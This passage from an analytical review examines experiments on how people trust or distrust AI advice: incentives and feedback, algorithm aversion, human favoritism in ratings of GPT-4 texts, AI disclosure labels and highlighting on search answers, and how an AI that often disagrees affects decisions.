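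The third experiment supports incentives, the main alternative to friction. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance at another $20 for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were checking more selectively, not just becoming more suspicious. None of the published results on friction show this as clearly.

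The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The feedback may well have mattered more, because it showed people that the chatbot was unreliable. An employer can easily pay for accuracy, but employees who summarise a company or assess a supplier rarely learn at once whether they were right. Even with both money and feedback, people followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

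#### Older models and frequent errors

All the experiments with a named AI used models that were old by December 2026. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4o, from 2024, as did Shaw and Nave. The Accenture article mentions only "ChatGPT", which was probably GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 at the time. The models' age doesn't invalidate the results, because the researchers planted or controlled many of the errors, and people may react to a confident mistake in much the same way whichever model makes it.

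The bigger problem is that errors were common in these experiments. Three of Ghosh and colleagues' five drafts had a flaw, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. If newer models make fewer mistakes, finding each one takes more checking. The ten-minute check, which took 400 minutes per error caught when 5 drafts in 100 contained a serious error, would take 2,000 if only 1 in 100 did. People who almost never find anything will probably also look less carefully.

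## Do people trust AI too much or too little?

Friction that adds doubt helps people who trust AI too much. Suppose an AI is right about 90% of loan applications. Overruling it improves accuracy only if a loan officer is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one, because there are nine times as many right ones. An officer who accepts every recommendation unread would benefit greatly from a prompt to check them. One who already overrules the AI on instinct would probably just do so more often. Several studies by Gosline and her collaborators bear on which habit is more common.

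### Cognitive style

In their 2019 work, Yang and Gosline asked Americans on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to imagine owning an investment portfolio. Participants chose what share of their advice should come from an algorithm and what share from a human. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind. The test includes the bat-and-ball puzzle and a question about how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5.

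People with higher test scores wanted more of their advice from the algorithm. The first four studies had 183, 270, 221 and 238 participants. One added decisions about health care, hiring and college admissions, and another used a longer version of the test. The main correlations were between 0.20 and 0.25, so test scores accounted for about 4% to 6% of the variation in people's choices. Yang writes in *Who resists algorithmic advice?* that the project later grew to about 2,450 participants. The journal Management Science rejected the paper but invited a new version, according to Yang's *Curriculum Vitae*.

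Stackpole writes in *AI ain't for everyone* that 62% "of the population" showed algorithm aversion in the early studies, although the participants were Mechanical Turk workers, who are not a representative sample. The participants who preferred humans to algorithms thought humans were generally more capable, empathic and responsive.

If deliberate thinkers lean towards algorithms, making people deliberate could increase their reliance on AI. This complicates the idea that friction works by moving people into System 2, the slower, more deliberate mode of thinking. In 2019, Yang and Gosline suggested that organisations wanting more people to seek AI advice could encourage reflection before people choose an adviser, but Gosline now recommends reflection to reduce uncritical reliance.

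Both recommendations could be right. The 2019 participants chose a source before seeing any advice, whereas the playback prompt at Commonwealth Bank concerns a particular recommendation. A reflective person might choose the algorithm because she expects it to be more accurate, then catch its mistakes. Expected accuracy explained part of the link between reflection and choosing the algorithm, according to an abstract for a talk at Harvard. But the studies measured only which adviser people wanted, so they can't show whether reflective people check advice better. They also compared different people, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a prompt makes an intuitive person reflect for a minute.

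### After the AI makes a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People were especially averse to the algorithm after watching it perform, even when it had beaten the human.

Zhang and Gosline tested the limits of this effect in a working paper, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022). Participants learned how large an error an AI or a human forecaster had made, then said which they preferred for a statistical prediction task. The aversion disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. In a later version, the researchers add that people did not abandon the AI when they learned that it and the human had made the same error.

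People seemed to judge the AI against a human forecaster rather than against what they had expected of it. For example, someone predicting exam scores might expect the AI to be off by 5 points and a human to be off by 15. If the AI is off by 10, she is disappointed but keeps using it. If it is off by 20, she switches to the human.

Zhang and Gosline call this updating "quite rational", but it depends on how accurately the person estimates human error. The radiologists and fact-checkers in Moehring's research overrated their own evidence relative to the AI's. Someone who does this would stop using a good AI too early. Friction that exposes the AI's mistakes could make this worse unless people also learn how often they would be wrong without the AI. However, the highlighting in the Accenture study had no significant effect on self-reported trust.

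### Human favoritism

In 2023, Zhang and Gosline ran an experiment on generative AI, which Walsh describes in *Study gauges how people perceive AI-created content* for MIT Sloan. Ten professional writers from Accenture wrote advertisements for five products, such as an air fryer, and messages for five campaigns, such as one to eat less junk food. The researchers collected four versions of each text, all under 100 words: one by a writer alone, one by GPT-4 alone, one by a writer working from GPT-4's draft, and one by GPT-4 working from a writer's draft.

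The researchers then recruited 1,203 people online. Each person rated ten texts, all made by the same method. One group knew nothing about how the texts were made. A second group knew about the four methods but not which one had produced their texts, and a third knew which one had. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who made the text | Rating with no information | Change when people knew who made it |
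|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.93 | +0.09 (p = 0.003) |
| Human expert, from GPT-4's draft | 4.95 | −0.004 (p = 0.91) |
| GPT-4, from a human expert's draft | 5.23 | +0.08 (p = 0.12) |
| GPT-4 | 5.29 | −0.05 (p = 0.35) |

People were also willing to pay about 20% more for a text when they knew an expert had written it. Knowing that GPT-4 was involved didn't significantly lower ratings, so Zhang and Gosline concluded that people show human favoritism rather than AI aversion. The experts' texts still scored lower than GPT-4's, even when people knew that experts had written them.

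This distinction between favoritism and aversion is less secure than it looks. Texts that GPT-4 made from a human draft gained almost as much as the experts' own, but only the experts' gain was statistically significant. The reported statistics also seem to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, even though some people give higher marks than others. Each change in the table compares two groups of about 100 people. If people's average ratings typically vary by 0.8 points, two such groups would often differ by 0.11 by chance, which is more than the effect. GPT-4's lead of 0.36 over the experts is much less vulnerable to this problem.

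Walsh writes that ratings rose for work "in which humans were involved", and quotes Zhang saying there is great benefit in people knowing that humans had a part in it. The experiment doesn't support that claim, because ratings didn't rise significantly for either kind of work done jointly by humans and AI.

Participants also knew that the experts came from one of the world's best consulting firms, so they may have been reacting to prestige. To check this, the researchers looked at people who knew about the four methods but not which one they were seeing. If a general expectation of quality raised ratings, these people should have given higher ratings too. They gave the experts' texts 4.80, lower than the 4.93 from people who knew nothing about the methods.

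That makes prestige a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. These people also knew that GPT-4 might have written what they were reading, and suspicion could have cancelled out the effect of prestige. They rated GPT-4's texts lower too, at 5.12 instead of 5.29. A group who believed an unknown amateur had written the texts would have been a better test.

### When the AI usually disagrees

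The 2026 conference report by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy includes preliminary results from Dawn He. Participants were more likely to change a yes-or-no decision to match the AI's recommendation when the AI usually disagreed with them than when it usually agreed. The report suggests that an agreeable AI makes people overconfident, while one that disagrees gives them more to learn from. People may still prefer to work with the agreeable one.

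Some of this could be because an AI that disagrees more often has more chances to change people's decisions. Suppose people face 100 decisions and give way in a quarter of disagreements, whichever AI they use. An AI that disagrees 60 times will change 15 decisions, and one that disagrees 20 times will change 5. To show that disagreement makes the AI more persuasive, He would need to compare the share of disagreements in which people gave way to each AI. The conference report doesn't specify whether she used this measure.

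Other research makes her explanation plausible. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's in 206 cases. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% of the time when they were most confident. If frequent agreement raises confidence, it could make people less likely to adopt an AI's answer when they disagree with it. Earlier work cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also found that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

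However, people often discount advice that is far from their own view, according to research cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026). That research is about the size of a single disagreement, whereas He varied how often disagreements happened.

If her finding holds, a second AI that regularly challenges the user could be a useful form of friction. But people would also follow that AI more, which helps only if the AI is right. The preliminary results don't show whether people's decisions improved.

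### Labels on search answers and stories

The IDE's largest experiment on trust in AI seems to contradict human favoritism. Haiwen Li, who also worked on the Accenture experiment, ran it with Sinan Aral, the IDE's director. The IDE and Accenture funded it. In March and April 2024, Li and Aral showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). They told one group of about 800 that AI had written the answers. They showed a similar group the same text as an ordinary search result and said that AI had not written it. The AI label lowered trust by 0.043 points on a 7-point scale and willingness to share the answer by 0.141.

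The effect on trust may be due to chance. Li and Aral randomly reassigned the people in their data to groups 500 times to see how often a difference that large would appear if the label had no effect. It appeared 27% of the time for trust, but only 2.4% of the time for sharing. Although the two experiments measured different things, Zhang and Gosline's estimate for GPT-4's texts, −0.05, was almost the same as Li and Aral's −0.043.

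Differences between people were clearer. Participants with a college degree, a job in technology or more experience of generative AI trusted the labelled answers more. Yang and Gosline had expected something similar for education, and warned that studies of students might overstate how favourably people in general view AI.

The experiment also tested highlighting, which is more relevant to friction. Some participants saw doubtful claims marked in orange, and some of them also saw well-supported claims marked in green. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157, more than three times the effect of the AI label. People also spent about five seconds less on each answer, apparently giving it a lower rating and moving on instead of checking it. Reference links raised trust by 0.091 and made people spend longer, but people trusted answers with broken or irrelevant links about as much as answers with valid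 ones.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy told members in its conference report that such highlighting helps people discount incorrect answers. But Li and Aral measured trust in each answer as a whole, so they can't tell whether people distrusted the claims that were wrong.

The penalty for AI is easier to see in creative writing. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who gave a text lower ratings when they believed AI had written it or helped to write it (*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*). Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans*. Readers seemed to find AI's work less authentic. Li, Liang and colleagues found a penalty for argumentative essays too, especially when AI had supplied new content instead of only helping with existing text (*How Does the Disclosure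 of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*).

Not every test finds a penalty for AI labels. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no label. Average ratings did not differ systematically, although people assumed that the stories labeled as AI had taken far less time to write. But with about 85 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.43 standard deviations. If ratings average 5 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is about 0.65 points, so the experiment could have missed a 6.2% penalty, which would be only 0.31 points.

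### Task, stakes, audience and date

The studies' dates don't explain much of their disagreement, since they all come from the same period. Zhang and Gosline published in 2023, the creative-writing experiments began in March of that year, and the search experiment took place a year later. Attitudes may have changed since then.

The task probably matters more. MIT Sloan (2025) summarises a review of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, in which how capable the AI seemed and how much the task seemed to call for personal treatment together predicted whether people chose AI or a human. An air fryer advertisement needs little personal treatment, but readers may value a poem partly because a person wrote it. How people approach the text seems to matter less. Raj and colleagues asked some readers to judge stories for artistry and others for quality and coherence, and the penalty did not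 differ significantly between the two groups.

An AI label may also matter more when people think they are seeing a mix of human and AI material. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the label lowered trust in Airbnb profiles only when people believed they were seeing both kinds. Zhang and Gosline's fully informed participants saw only one kind of text, which could help explain why the GPT-4 label had so little effect. It can't fully explain it, because many of the readers in the creative-writing experiments rated only one text and still penalised AI.

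The label experiments reveal little about how stakes affect trust in AI. Zhang and Gosline paid participants $1.50 and Li and Aral paid them $2.40 regardless of their answers, so nobody lost anything by trusting a bad text. The results are also hard for companies to apply, because online participants judging finished work are in a very different position from bank employees who must produce it.

The largest difference is between what people say about AI and what they do with it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites research showing that this difference is common. A reader can give a story a lower rating because AI wrote it, then copy a wrong revenue figure from a chatbot. Most of the label experiments measured ratings, so they are weak evidence about whether people rely too much on AI at work.

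The experiments that measured behaviour suggest instead that trust in AI depends on whether people already have their own basis for an answer. Radiologists and fact-checkers, who had their own evidence, gave the AI too little weight. Shaw and Nave's participants often adopted a chatbot's wrong answers, and Accenture's control group, who started from a finished draft, missed most of what it left out. These studies differ in many other ways, but the pattern makes sense because it is much easier to doubt an AI when one already has an answer to defend. If so, employees working from an AI's draft may need a reason to question it, while radiologists who have already read the X-ray may need a reason to reconsider their own conclusions.
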